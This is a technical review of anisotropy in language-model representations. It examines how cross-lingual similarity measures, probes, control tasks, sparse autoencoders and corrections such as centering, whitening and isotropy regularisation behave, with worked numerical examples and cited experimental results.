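As an outside check, Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned 21 models on English examples of five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested them in up to nine other languages. The transfer score is their average result. The table shows six of the models, with the first two measures taken at the best layer and the other two averaged over layers.

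| Model | Mixture-model score | Neighbor overlap | CKA | Neuron correlation | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

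XGLM-4.5B shows the disagreement most clearly. The mixture-model score puts this multilingual model level with OPT-6.7B, which learned mostly from English, yet its transfer is much better. Across all 21 models, the measures differ widely in how well they track transfer:

| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | Controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | p-value within families |
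|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor overlap | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| Neuron correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Mixture-model score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

The last column comes from a test that shuffles transfer scores only among models of the same family. Neuron correlation fails this test, so its high correlation with transfer mainly reflects differences between families, whose training data and design also vary.

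### Why the mixture-model score misleads

The mixture-model score is the error rate of a classifier that predicts each token's language. With ten equally common languages, a classifier with no information about language would score 0.90, which is what Qwen3-8B scored. In every model with a high score, two components held 98% of the variance at the layer where the score peaked. At those layers, the language probes from the same study performed at chance on the two components and reached 96–99% accuracy on the remaining directions. A high score therefore means that those two directions lack language information, even though the full hidden state contains it.

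Holmström and colleagues say that language identity has been relocated to the low-variance directions. The probes show where the information is, but not that it moved. If massive activations create the two dominant directions, the information could stay where it was while the principal components change.

Low scores can mislead too, because the procedure classifies the same tokens it used to fit the distributions. For XGLM-4.5B, it fitted each language's distribution to 10,000 tokens in about 1,700 dimensions. If all ten languages had exactly the same normal distribution, a token's average squared distance, in units of the fitted variances, would be about 1,700 from the center of its own language and about 2,050 from the center of any other. Nearly every token would seem to fit its own language best, and the score would be close to zero despite complete overlap. The number of retained components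 can therefore push the score toward either extreme, regardless of how much the languages overlap.

Instruction fine-tuning raised the mixture-model score of BLOOM-560M from 0.21 to 0.84, but neighbor overlap rose only from 0.25 to 0.37. Sharing between languages may well have increased, but the number of components at the best layer also fell from 20 to 2, which probably exaggerated the change. In BLOOM-1.1B, both measures jumped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 of pretraining, so a change in geometry can also accompany a real change in how languages mix.

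### CKA and neighbor overlap

Holmström and colleagues attribute CKA's failure to the shared direction of the narrow cone. A common offset can't be responsible, however, because they center the hidden states before computing CKA. Dominant directions are a more likely cause. If λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along the principal components in two languages, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between component i in one language and component j in the other across translated sentences, then

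CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼrᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

In a CKA comparison of two clouds shaped like cloud B, with variance 9,000 along one direction and 1 along each of the other 999, the pair of long axes has 81 million times the weight of any other matching pair of directions. CKA would therefore be almost 1 for two languages that agreed only on the long axis, and about 0.00001 for two that agreed on everything except the long axis.

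Averaging over tokens could make this worse. A massive activation at the first token adds the same large vector to every sentence's average, divided by the number of tokens in the sentence. The dominant direction would then mostly reflect sentence length, which tends to be similar across translations. This is an inference, and it would not explain the results for OPT-6.7B, which has no such dominant direction at the layer examined.

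Neuron correlation does not depend on the mean or scale of a coordinate, so an outlier dimension counts no more than any other. But a dominant direction spread over many coordinates could still affect most of the correlations.

Neighbor overlap is the best supported of the four measures, but the 21 models come from only five families, and without the OPT models the correlation with transfer falls to 0.78. XGLM-7.5B is an exception to the pattern, with the best average transfer in its family (0.60 by the reported task results) but the lowest neighbor overlap (0.24).

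Linear probes on the full hidden states could identify the language in every model, so a high neighbor overlap also doesn't mean that a model has stopped distinguishing languages. Overlap can be high even when probes succeed if the differences between languages are small compared with other differences between tokens. In that case, dominant directions could raise the overlap by hiding language differences, and centering would not remove this effect. XGLM-4.5B reached an overlap of 0.44 with its variance spread over many directions, so high overlap does not require a few dominant ones. Recomputing the overlap after equalizing the variance across directions would show how much the score depends on differences in variance.

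### Clustering and mixture models

K-means clustering assigns hidden states to a chosen number of centers to minimize the total squared distance to the nearest center. A common offset doesn't change the clusters, because the centers shift with the data. In the example with ten wide directions, cutting the cloud in half across one of them would reduce the mean squared distance by about 6,400, compared with about 1.4 for cutting it between the two classes. With two centers, k-means would therefore divide one of the wide directions, even though it contains no clusters.

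Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, derives a similar result for mixtures of round normal distributions. Suppose that K components all start at the data's mean and share a precision β, which is one over their variance. When the components begin to separate along a direction in which the data have variance v, the curvature of the loss is

(β/K)(1 − βv)

While βv is below 1, the curvature is positive and the components return to the mean. As the components narrow and β rises, the direction with the largest variance reaches the threshold first, at β = 1/λ₁. In the example, the components could first split along a wide direction when their standard deviation fell to 100. A split along the class direction, which has a total variance of 2, would require a standard deviation of 1.4 or less.

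Yang proposes using the ratio of β to its threshold to detect emerging structure during training, without needing labels. Because the threshold depends only on the largest variance, a growing massive activation could also move the ratio past 1, even if no new concepts had formed.

A mixture model can adapt to stretched data if each component has its own full covariance matrix, so an invertible linear map does not change which mixture fits best. But for d = 4,096, each covariance matrix has about 8.4 million values to estimate. Researchers therefore often reduce the hidden states to their leading principal components first, which brings back the dependence on dominant directions.

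### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder represents each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, usually called features, chosen from a large learned dictionary. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error while penalizing or limiting the number of active features. A learned bias can absorb an offset shared by all hidden states, but dominant directions still have more influence because the reconstruction error is a squared Euclidean distance.

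Suppose the hidden states have 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 100 in ten of them and 1 in the rest. An autoencoder that reproduced only the ten wide directions would explain 99% of the variance and miss everything in the other 990. High explained variance therefore does not guarantee that the features include a weak signal. The autoencoder could learn that signal eventually, but failing to explain 1% of the variance in the wide directions would add about as much to the reconstruction error as ignoring all the others.

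Yang trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Pythia-160M, one of the models that saturate, with the language model frozen. Yang measured each feature's purity, or how consistently it responded to one part of speech. Features in the top tenth for purity after 5% of the autoencoder's training had an average purity of 0.82 at the end, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 by chance. Early differences thus persist, although the rank correlation between early and final purity was only 0.41.

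Increasing the dictionary from 256 to 8,192 features lowered the reconstruction error from 0.11 to 0.015 but lowered average purity from 0.725 to 0.370. Part of this decline is an artifact of the test, which had only 15 parts of speech, because a larger dictionary can represent finer distinctions. The experiment did not compare checkpoints of Pythia, so it does not show how saturation affects the features.

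### When a neural-network probe helps

A neural-network probe with one hidden layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result and combines the outputs. Like a linear probe, it can compensate for any invertible linear map of the hidden states by adjusting its weights and intercepts, in this case those of the first layer. Its advantage over a linear probe is that it can separate classes that no weighted sum can.

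Suppose one class consists of hidden states at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other of hidden states at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean zero, so a linear probe can do no better than guess. A network can compute

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|

which is 2 for the first class and −2 for the second. A nearest-neighbor search would also succeed here, provided that other directions did not swamp these two.

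In practice, scale affects a network from the start of training. In the 1,000-dimensional example above, random starting weights of the usual size give each hidden unit an input with a standard deviation of about 10, and the ten wide directions account for 99% of its variance. A class gap of 2 along one of the other directions shifts the input by only about 0.06, so the class initially has almost no effect on the hidden units. The network has to learn large weights for that direction, which takes many steps and conflicts with any penalty on the weights.

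A common offset causes a different problem in the many networks that use rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. In cloud A, where the offset has length 100 and every direction has variance 1, about a third of these units would begin more than three standard deviations from their threshold. Each would be on for almost every hidden state or off for almost every one. The units that were on would act linearly, and those that were off would contribute nothing, until training moved the thresholds.

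A network may therefore do worse than a linear probe even though it can express more. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that, in models supervised on content, replacing a linear probe with a network with one hidden layer raised accuracy from 96.1% to 96.9% in a transformer layer and from 80.4% to 85.2% in a Mamba layer. In transformers supervised on size, the same change lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 52.5% in one layer and from 57.2% to 51.7% in another. A suitable network could at least match the linear probe, so the lower figures must reflect problems in training or overfitting.

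The score used to compare probes can also hide their differences. In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) trained probes on BERT, GPT-2 and two other models to predict a phrase's hidden state from those of its two parts. They scored each prediction by its cosine similarity with the true vector. If random phrases have an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with each other, a probe that ignores its input and always predicts the average direction scores √0.99, or about 0.995.

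Liu and Neubig corrected for this by also comparing each prediction with a randomly chosen phrase and taking the ratio of the two cosine distances. On this ratio, a weighted sum with an offset still beat a three-layer network in most cases. But the network had to predict 768 coordinates through only 300 units, so the result does not show that the relation is purely linear.

No probe, however powerful, can recover information that a layer has lost. If two inputs with different answers produce the same hidden state, every probe must give them the same answer. More generally, a probe's accuracy cannot exceed the average, over all hidden states h, of the largest probability P(answer | h). Applying an invertible map to the hidden states leaves this limit unchanged, but a projection or rounding step can lower it.

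### Control tasks

A powerful probe can learn a task largely by itself, with little help from the hidden states. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with a control task, in which each word is given a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn this task only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

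The experiments tested the first layer of ELMo on English news text. The second task in the table was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The simplest probe for this task was bilinear, meaning it scores pairs of hidden states with one matrix.

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
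| Part of speech | Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency | Network, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the larger network gained only 0.1 percentage points on the real task but was far better at memorizing random tags, so its small advantage is weak evidence of nonlinear structure. On dependencies it gained 3.3 points, which could reflect nonlinear structure or its greater capacity. Reducing the number of hidden units made the networks more selective, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain them, did not do so consistently.

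Selectivity depends on both the probe and the hidden states. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower part-of-speech accuracy than the first, at 96.6%, but higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps with both part-of-speech tagging and the control task. Anisotropy could have a similar effect. If a change of scale makes word identity harder for a probe to learn, selectivity rises even though the hidden states contain no more grammatical information. Comparing checkpoints therefore requires running a control task at each one and examining both part-of-speech and control accuracy.

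*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining models, still presents selectivity as a standard check and treats a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. A low value does not show that the property is missing, since the linear probe and the large network read the same ELMo hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises another objection. Its own method was the least selective on a control task but the most selective on another of its tests. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that random labels measure only what the probe has learned.

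### What a nonlinear probe found in function vectors

The conclusions of *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) depend on control tasks. The paper studies function vectors. A function vector is the average hidden state after prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average after prompts without them. Adding it to a hidden state can make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tested 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 72 task-model combinations.

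In 10 of them, the function vector worked but the logit lens failed at every layer, placing the correct answer among its ten highest-scoring tokens less than 10% of the time. Nadaf then trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on hidden states from prompts without examples, and tested it on words it had not seen. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical network on randomly shuffled answers, and counted the result only if the first network's accuracy was at least 5 percentage points higher than the control's.

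The network found the answer in five of the ten cases. The clearest case was the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, where the logit lens reached 8%, the network 91% and the control 35%. The control also prevented six false positives. On the task of naming an object's color, the networks reached 82–88% in all six models, but the controls reached 88–99% because there are so few common colors that a list of ten covers most answers, whatever the object.

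Nadaf interprets the five successes as evidence of nonlinearly encoded information. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it doesn't include a trained linear probe. The logit lens reads only the directions that W uses at the last layer, and such a probe might have found the answers in other directions.

A restricted version of the tuned lens, which could only rescale and shift each coordinate, made little difference. Anisotropy may be one reason, because Nadaf trained the lens to minimize the squared distance to the last layer's hidden states, and directions with large variance dominate that distance. In Nadaf's analysis, layers that needed larger corrections tended to gain less in readability.

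The five failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Three of them concern colors, where the top-ten score can hardly distinguish a good probe from a poor one. A fourth concerns synonyms, where the dataset has 88 words in total. Most of the held-out answers had probably never appeared in training, so the probe could not learn what their hidden states look like. Even if a hidden state lacks the answer, the model may still be able to produce it, because a function vector could cause later attention layers to retrieve the answer from another token.

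### Probes across training

The most direct evidence on saturation would come from probes trained at successive checkpoints of a model that gets worse during training. Van der Wal and colleagues came closest to this when they trained linear probes at checkpoints of their ten Pythia runs per model size. The probes covered seven tasks, including parts of speech, named entities, sentiment and topic. The training objective added a penalty for complicated weights to the prediction error, so that a probe could not simply memorize the labels.

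Scores began to improve at about step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000. After that, they stayed stable on most tasks, except in the smaller models. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that saturation also appears in the representations, and note that small changes late in training can lower the scores of the 14-million-parameter model.

The study does not isolate the last layer, where the geometry changes most and average cosine similarity jumps. Each probe uses a learned weighted sum of all the layers, so if the last layer became less useful, the probe could rely more on the others, which would hide much of the decline. A drop in scores could be partly due to the penalty on large weights, because a signal that shrinks relative to the rest of the hidden state needs larger weights. The probes are also all linear.

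The researchers also measured how far the probes' weights turned between checkpoints. The angle peaked early and fell to about 20° by the end of training, roughly following the learning rate. Such angles also change when the hidden states stretch, so they do not measure information alone.

The method comes from *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023), which followed five BERT models over 2 million training steps with nine tasks. Scores for parts of speech and topic reached 90% of their final value within 10,000 steps. Scores for named entities, sentiment and inference between sentences were still improving after 100,000 steps, and there was no general late decline. These models have the same hidden dimension as Pythia-160M, 768, so width alone does not make probe scores fall. However, BERT learns to fill in masked words, and *Subspace Chronicles* did not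 study a model known to saturate.

Neither study compares linear and nonlinear probes on the last layer before and after saturation, so the predictions in the table are inferred from the geometry. They apply to a property that does not lie along the dominant directions.

| Readout of the last layer | Only the common offset grows | Only dominant directions grow | The layer loses the information |
|---|---|---|---|
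| Linear probe, fully trained without a penalty | No change | No change | Falls if the information was linearly readable |
| Neural-network probe, briefly trained on raw hidden states | May fall | Falls | Falls |
| Euclidean neighbors and k-means | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Cosine neighbors | May change | Falls | Falls |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Little change | Weak features may disappear | Falls |

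If a property lies along a dominant direction, neighbors and clusters may reveal it more clearly. This could happen with token frequency in the small Pythia models if frequency is linked to the dominant direction of W, as suspected.

The rise in loss shows that the model's output layer predicts worse, but the last hidden states may still contain the information it needs. To test this, one could train new output layers on frozen hidden states, one on states from before the collapse and one on states from after it. If the two performed equally well, the problem would lie in the original output layer. If the later one performed worse, a nonlinear probe could show whether the information was still present but harder for a linear layer to use. If the nonlinear probe also performed worse on the later states, that would suggest the information had been lost, provided that both probes had enough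 examples and well-scaled inputs.

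## Correcting anisotropy, and whether it helps

Comparing hidden states by cosine or distance can miss information because of a common offset or a few dominant directions, so researchers often transform the states first. The usual corrections are centering, scaling each coordinate, removing the top principal components, and whitening. All of them work on a trained model and need only a sample of its hidden states.

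Four two-dimensional hidden states are enough to compare the corrections: (13, 3), (7, −3), (11, −1) and (9, 1). Their mean is (10, 0) and their average pairwise cosine similarity is 0.93.

### Centering and scaling

Centering subtracts (10, 0) from each hidden state, which gives (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average cosine falls to −0.33, the lowest possible value for four vectors. The shape of the cloud stays the same, with variance 9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and variance 1 along (1, −1).

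Centering takes one pass through the sample and stores d numbers. It distorts the representations when the mean is far from typical tokens. Suppose one sampled token in a hundred has a massive activation of 1,000 in a coordinate where the others are close to 0. The mean of that coordinate is about 10, so centering moves every ordinary token to about −10, an offset it did not have before. Leaving first tokens out of the sample largely avoids this.

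The choice of mean also matters. Subtracting each language's own mean can make translations easier to match, but it gives all the languages the same mean, so a linear probe can no longer tell them apart.

Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which does not help here. Both coordinates have variance 5, so dividing shrinks the cloud evenly and leaves nine times as much variance along one diagonal as along the other.

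### Removing the top components

Mu and Viswanath went further with their static word vectors. They centered the vectors, computed the principal components u₁, u₂, … and subtracted each vector's projections on the first D of them:

v′ = v − μ − Σᵢ (uᵢ·(v − μ))uᵢ, with i running from 1 to D

*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) uses this form. The original algorithm projects v instead of v − μ, which leaves a small constant offset in the removed directions. As a rule of thumb, D is about d/100, or 3 for vectors with 300 dimensions.

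The first two components largely tracked word frequency, which has little to do with meaning, so removing them should make cosines follow meaning more closely. On seven sets of word pairs with human similarity ratings, removing them raised the rank correlation between cosines and ratings by 0.017 on average for word2vec and GloVe, though the correlation fell in one of the 14 comparisons, from 0.770 to 0.744. Scores for sentence similarity improved by 4% on average over 21 datasets. Scores for word analogies improved by only 0.4%, probably because analogies rely on differences between vectors, and subtracting one vector from another already cancels much of what they share.

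The drawback is that the removed directions cannot be recovered. With D = 1, the hidden states (13, 3) and (7, −3) from the example both become (0, 0), so no readout can distinguish them, even though they were the two furthest apart.

Removing the top principal component is especially likely to erase a property that separates hidden states well, because the separation adds variance. Suppose two equally common classes have means at 2 and −2 along one direction, with variance 1 within each class, so the total variance along that direction is 5. A linear probe could classify 97.7% of the hidden states correctly, but if no other direction has a variance above 4, removing the top component reduces the probe's accuracy to 50%.

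Whether this happens depends on the property. Removing the top two components would barely affect a language probe on the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, but it could delete much of the signal that Kazei used to predict refusals in Qwen3-1.7B. The d/100 rule, which nobody derived for hidden states, would remove about 20 components from Qwen3-1.7B.

### Whitening by hand

Whitening gives every direction the same variance without deleting any. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, then

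h′ = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

For the four centered hidden states, the covariance matrix Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The principal components lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with standard deviations 3 and 1, so whitening divides the part of each vector along (1, 1) by 3 and leaves the part along (1, −1) unchanged.

Any vector (x, y) is the sum of ((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2), which lies along the first diagonal, and ((x − y)/2, (y − x)/2), which lies along the second. Dividing the first part by 3 and adding the second gives

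((2x − y)/3, (2y − x)/3)

The rows of Σ^(−1/2) are therefore (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). The matrix maps (3, 3) to (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Together with their negatives, these points form the corners of a square. The four points have variance 1 in every direction, and their coordinates are uncorrelated.

Because whitening equalizes variance, it also gives directions that contain only noise as much weight as the rest. Suppose 10 directions with variance 100 carry information and 990 directions with variance 0.01 contain only rounding errors. The errors account for 1% of the average squared distance between hidden states before whitening and 99% after it.

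### Estimating the covariance matrix

Whitening also needs far more data than centering. A sample of n hidden states varies in at most n − 1 directions, so if n is d or less, Σ has no inverse. One could whiten only the directions in which the sample does vary, but this has a drastic effect. As long as the sample varies in all n − 1 directions, the whitened vectors zᵢ satisfy

zᵢ·zᵢ = n − 1 and zᵢ·zⱼ = −1 for i ≠ j

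Whitening 500 hidden states in 4,096 dimensions would give every pair the same cosine similarity, −0.002, whatever the texts were about.

A larger sample reduces the problem only gradually. Suppose the hidden states have a true variance of 1 in every direction, d is large, and n is twice d. By chance, the variances along the sample's principal components still range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Whitening with this estimate would give new hidden states a variance of about 12 along one direction and 0.34 along another, making an isotropic distribution anisotropic.

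The standard remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a more stable matrix T:

Σ_ζ = (1 − ζ)Σ + ζT, with ζ between 0 and 1

T can be a multiple of the identity matrix or a covariance matrix from a larger sample. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) tested the second option on an artificial cloud of points with 768 dimensions. With samples of fewer than 768 points, the ordinary IsoScore was far below the true value of 0.86. Mixing in a covariance matrix from 75,000 other points made the estimate much more stable, even with a sample of only 700.

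A simpler version adds a constant a to every variance before whitening. A direction with variance v then has variance v/(v + a), the same factor by which ridge regression shrinks a coefficient. With a = 1, the 990 noisy directions account for about half of the squared distance instead of 99%. But a weak signal with variance 0.01 shrinks as much as the noise, so the best value of a depends on which signals one wants to keep.

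The table compares the corrections for d = 4,096. Only an irreversible correction can affect an ideal linear probe.

| Correction | Numbers to store | Removes a common offset | Evens out dominant directions | Ideal linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | 4,096 | Yes | No | Unchanged |
| Standardizing | 8,192 | Yes | If they follow single coordinates | Unchanged |
| Removing the top 41 components | About 172,000 | Yes | Deletes them | May get worse |
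| Whitening with shrinkage | About 16.8 million | Yes | Mostly | Unchanged |

### An inner product built from W

Whitening usually uses the covariance of the hidden states. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) instead uses the covariance of the rows of W. It argues, as does *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), that the training loss depends only on the scores Wh, which stay the same when W and the hidden states change in compensating ways. The loss therefore gives no reason to expect ordinary cosines between rows of W to reflect meaning.

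Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if either can change without the other. Sex and language are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They look for an inner product, a generalized dot product, under which the directions of separable concepts are perpendicular.

To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of any separable one. Whether a word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In coordinates that run along d mutually separable concepts, the covariance matrix C of the rows of W is then diagonal. This fixes the axes but leaves the scale of each one open, so d numbers remain free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1, while acknowledging that they have no principle for this choice, and get

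⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀC⁻¹y

This equals the ordinary dot product after whitening the rows of W, the form given in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of how languages overlap. To keep the predictions the same, the hidden states must be multiplied by C^(1/2) rather than whitened. This stretches them along the directions in which the rows of W vary most, so the correction can make them more anisotropic.

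Park and colleagues tested the inner product on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, such as singular and plural or English and French. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the difference between the two words' rows over 4 to 63 word pairs. For 26 of the concepts, these differences pointed in a similar direction. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, but those for related concepts, such as the verb forms, were not.

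The ordinary dot product separated concepts fairly well in LLaMA-2. It failed most clearly on the direction from frequent to infrequent words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts. The new inner product reduced this overlap, which would make sense if frequency dominates the variance of W. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed to separate the concepts, but the new inner product still did.

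*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles mean little. It repeated the experiments from a follow-up paper on hierarchies of concepts, but used emotions and categories made of random words such as "toaster" and "penguin". After whitening, the random categories looked as orthogonal as the real ones, and so did categories in an untrained W. Joy and sadness were also nearly orthogonal, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

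The reason is the same as for the 500 whitened hidden states. If W had no more rows than dimensions, whitening would put all the rows at equal angles. The effect is weaker when W has more rows than dimensions, but random directions in 4,096 dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, with cosines typically within about 0.016 of zero. Right angles between unrelated concepts are therefore expected whether or not the theory is true, so they are weak evidence for it.

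The objection does not affect Park and colleagues' other results. For the context "Long live the", they multiplied the male-to-female direction by C⁻¹ and added it to the last hidden state. "Queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. Their method covers only the last layer, because the model does not apply W directly to earlier hidden states.

### Changing isotropy during training

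Other methods act during training. Gao and colleagues' penalty adds the average cosine similarity to the loss, and Coupled Adam keeps the embedding rows from drifting together. When Rudman and Eickhoff applied the cosine penalty to last-layer hidden states, it mainly moved their mean toward zero. The variance stayed concentrated, with isotropy scores of at most 0.007 out of 1 in three models fine-tuned on film reviews.

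Their own method, I-STAR, targets the variance. It pools the hidden states of all layers in a batch, shrinks their covariance matrix toward one from a large sample, and computes a differentiable version of IsoScore. The loss is then

L = prediction loss + λ(1 − IsoScore)

A positive λ pushes the model toward isotropy, and a negative λ away from it. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase detection and question answering, with five random seeds each. The table compares the results with ordinary fine-tuning, in points out of 100.

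| Model | Tasks improved by a negative λ | Average change, negative λ | Average change, cosine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 6 of 9 | +0.50 | −1.33 |
| BERT | 8 of 9 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| DistilBERT | 7 of 9 | +0.25 | −0.31 |

The gains are small, often no larger than the variation between seeds, and I-STAR had extra settings to tune, which gave it more chances of a good result. The trend across values of λ is more convincing. On most tasks, performance fell as isotropy rose, though ALBERT showed no clear trend on two tasks.

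All three models are encoders from 2018 and 2019. Fine-tuning is also a special case, because most of the tasks have only a few possible answers, which a model can separate along a few directions. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether isotropy would help or harm a model during pretraining.

### Where corrections have helped

Correcting anisotropy most clearly helps readouts that use a fixed formula. Besides the results for word vectors, Holmström and colleagues cite two studies of multilingual models, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) and Hämmerl and colleagues (2023). Both found that making the vectors more isotropic after training improved measures of similarity in meaning between sentences in different languages.

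Corrections have helped less with models that learn their own weights. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, Ding and colleagues (2022) found that restoring isotropy often brought no statistically significant gain. Rudman and Eickhoff similarly report that performance improved only minimally when Zhou and colleagues (2020) placed a modified form of whitening between BERT and its classifier. One would expect this if the classifier can compensate for anisotropy by itself.

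Two results do not fit this division. Mu and Viswanath's correction also improved text classification by neural networks in 34 of 40 tests, by 2.85% on average. This may be because networks can be slow to learn from badly scaled inputs. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found that anisotropy did little harm to text clustering, even though clustering relies on distances. This would make sense if the categories lay along the dominant directions, as broad topics might.

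Most of this evidence concerns word vectors or encoders from before 2023. Holmström and colleagues compared decoders, some from 2025, and found that centering barely changed the token-level neighbor score. They warn that centering could have a larger effect on a model whose representations form a differently shaped cloud, and that their findings may not apply to encoders.

Current decoders also don't seem to need correction to perform well, since the most anisotropic families in that comparison transferred best between languages. Bernas and colleagues suggest that anisotropy may even help by reducing the number of dimensions a very large model effectively uses. That remains a hypothesis because the same families also had the most training data.

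### Can clustered data be isotropic?

The main theoretical argument against isotropy as a goal comes from *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, by Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh. It holds that a high IsoScore conflicts with tight clusters, as measured by the silhouette score, and with the objective of a linear classifier. For one hidden state, the silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that the clusters overlap.

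If the average score is exactly 1, every a is 0, so each of the K clusters has shrunk to a single point. Their variance then lies along at most K − 1 directions, and IsoScore can be at most

(K − 2) / (d − 1)

For ten clusters in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.002. Both scores can be perfect when there are more than d clusters, as they are for the four tight clusters on a plane.

The earlier example of two round balls in 1,000 dimensions has looser clusters. The balls are centered on opposite sides of the origin, each about 95 units from it. Two hidden states are typically about 45 units apart if they are in the same ball and about 195 if they are in different balls. The silhouette score is 0.77 and the IsoScore is 0.0002.

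Whitening shrinks the data along the axis between the balls by a factor of about 95, leaving their centers 2 apart. The typical distance between two points is 44.70 within a ball and 44.74 between balls. The silhouette score falls to 0.001, the IsoScore rises to 1, and k-means would no longer find the two groups. A linear probe can still separate the balls perfectly, because each is now very thin along that axis.

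The argument therefore holds for distances when there are few clusters, but isotropic data can still be linearly separable. A classifier's training loss favors anisotropy because it keeps falling as the gap between classes widens, which fits the I-STAR results. The case is weaker for language models because their vocabularies have far more than d entries, so the number of classes alone does not force the last hidden states to be anisotropic.

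### Choosing a correction for each readout

Based on the examples and experiments above, the right correction depends on whether the readout can adapt to the geometry of the representations and on where the property of interest lies.

| Readout | Correction to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or neural-network probe | Standardize; whiten with shrinkage if training is still slow | Removing components may delete the property |
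| Cosine similarity | Center, then compare with shrunk whitening | Whitening amplifies noise |
| Euclidean neighbors and k-means | Compare raw and whitened distances | Whitening may erase real clusters |
| Sparse autoencoder | Leave out first tokens, then center | Weak features may still disappear |
| Comparison of concepts in W | The inner product of Park and colleagues | Unrelated directions look orthogonal by default |

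Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting at least the average cosine similarity and the number of components that account for most of the variance, both at the same layer as the readout. It is most useful to report the average cosine before and after centering, because the difference shows how much of it comes from an offset. Readers also need to know whether the sample includes first tokens and how its size compares with d, since Rudman and Eickhoff found that small samples make a cloud look less isotropic than it is.

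Researchers should estimate the correction on training data only, apply it unchanged to the test data, and report the readout's results with and without it. Kulkarni and colleagues advise using such geometric measures to compare models only when the models' training settings match, and alongside performance tests.
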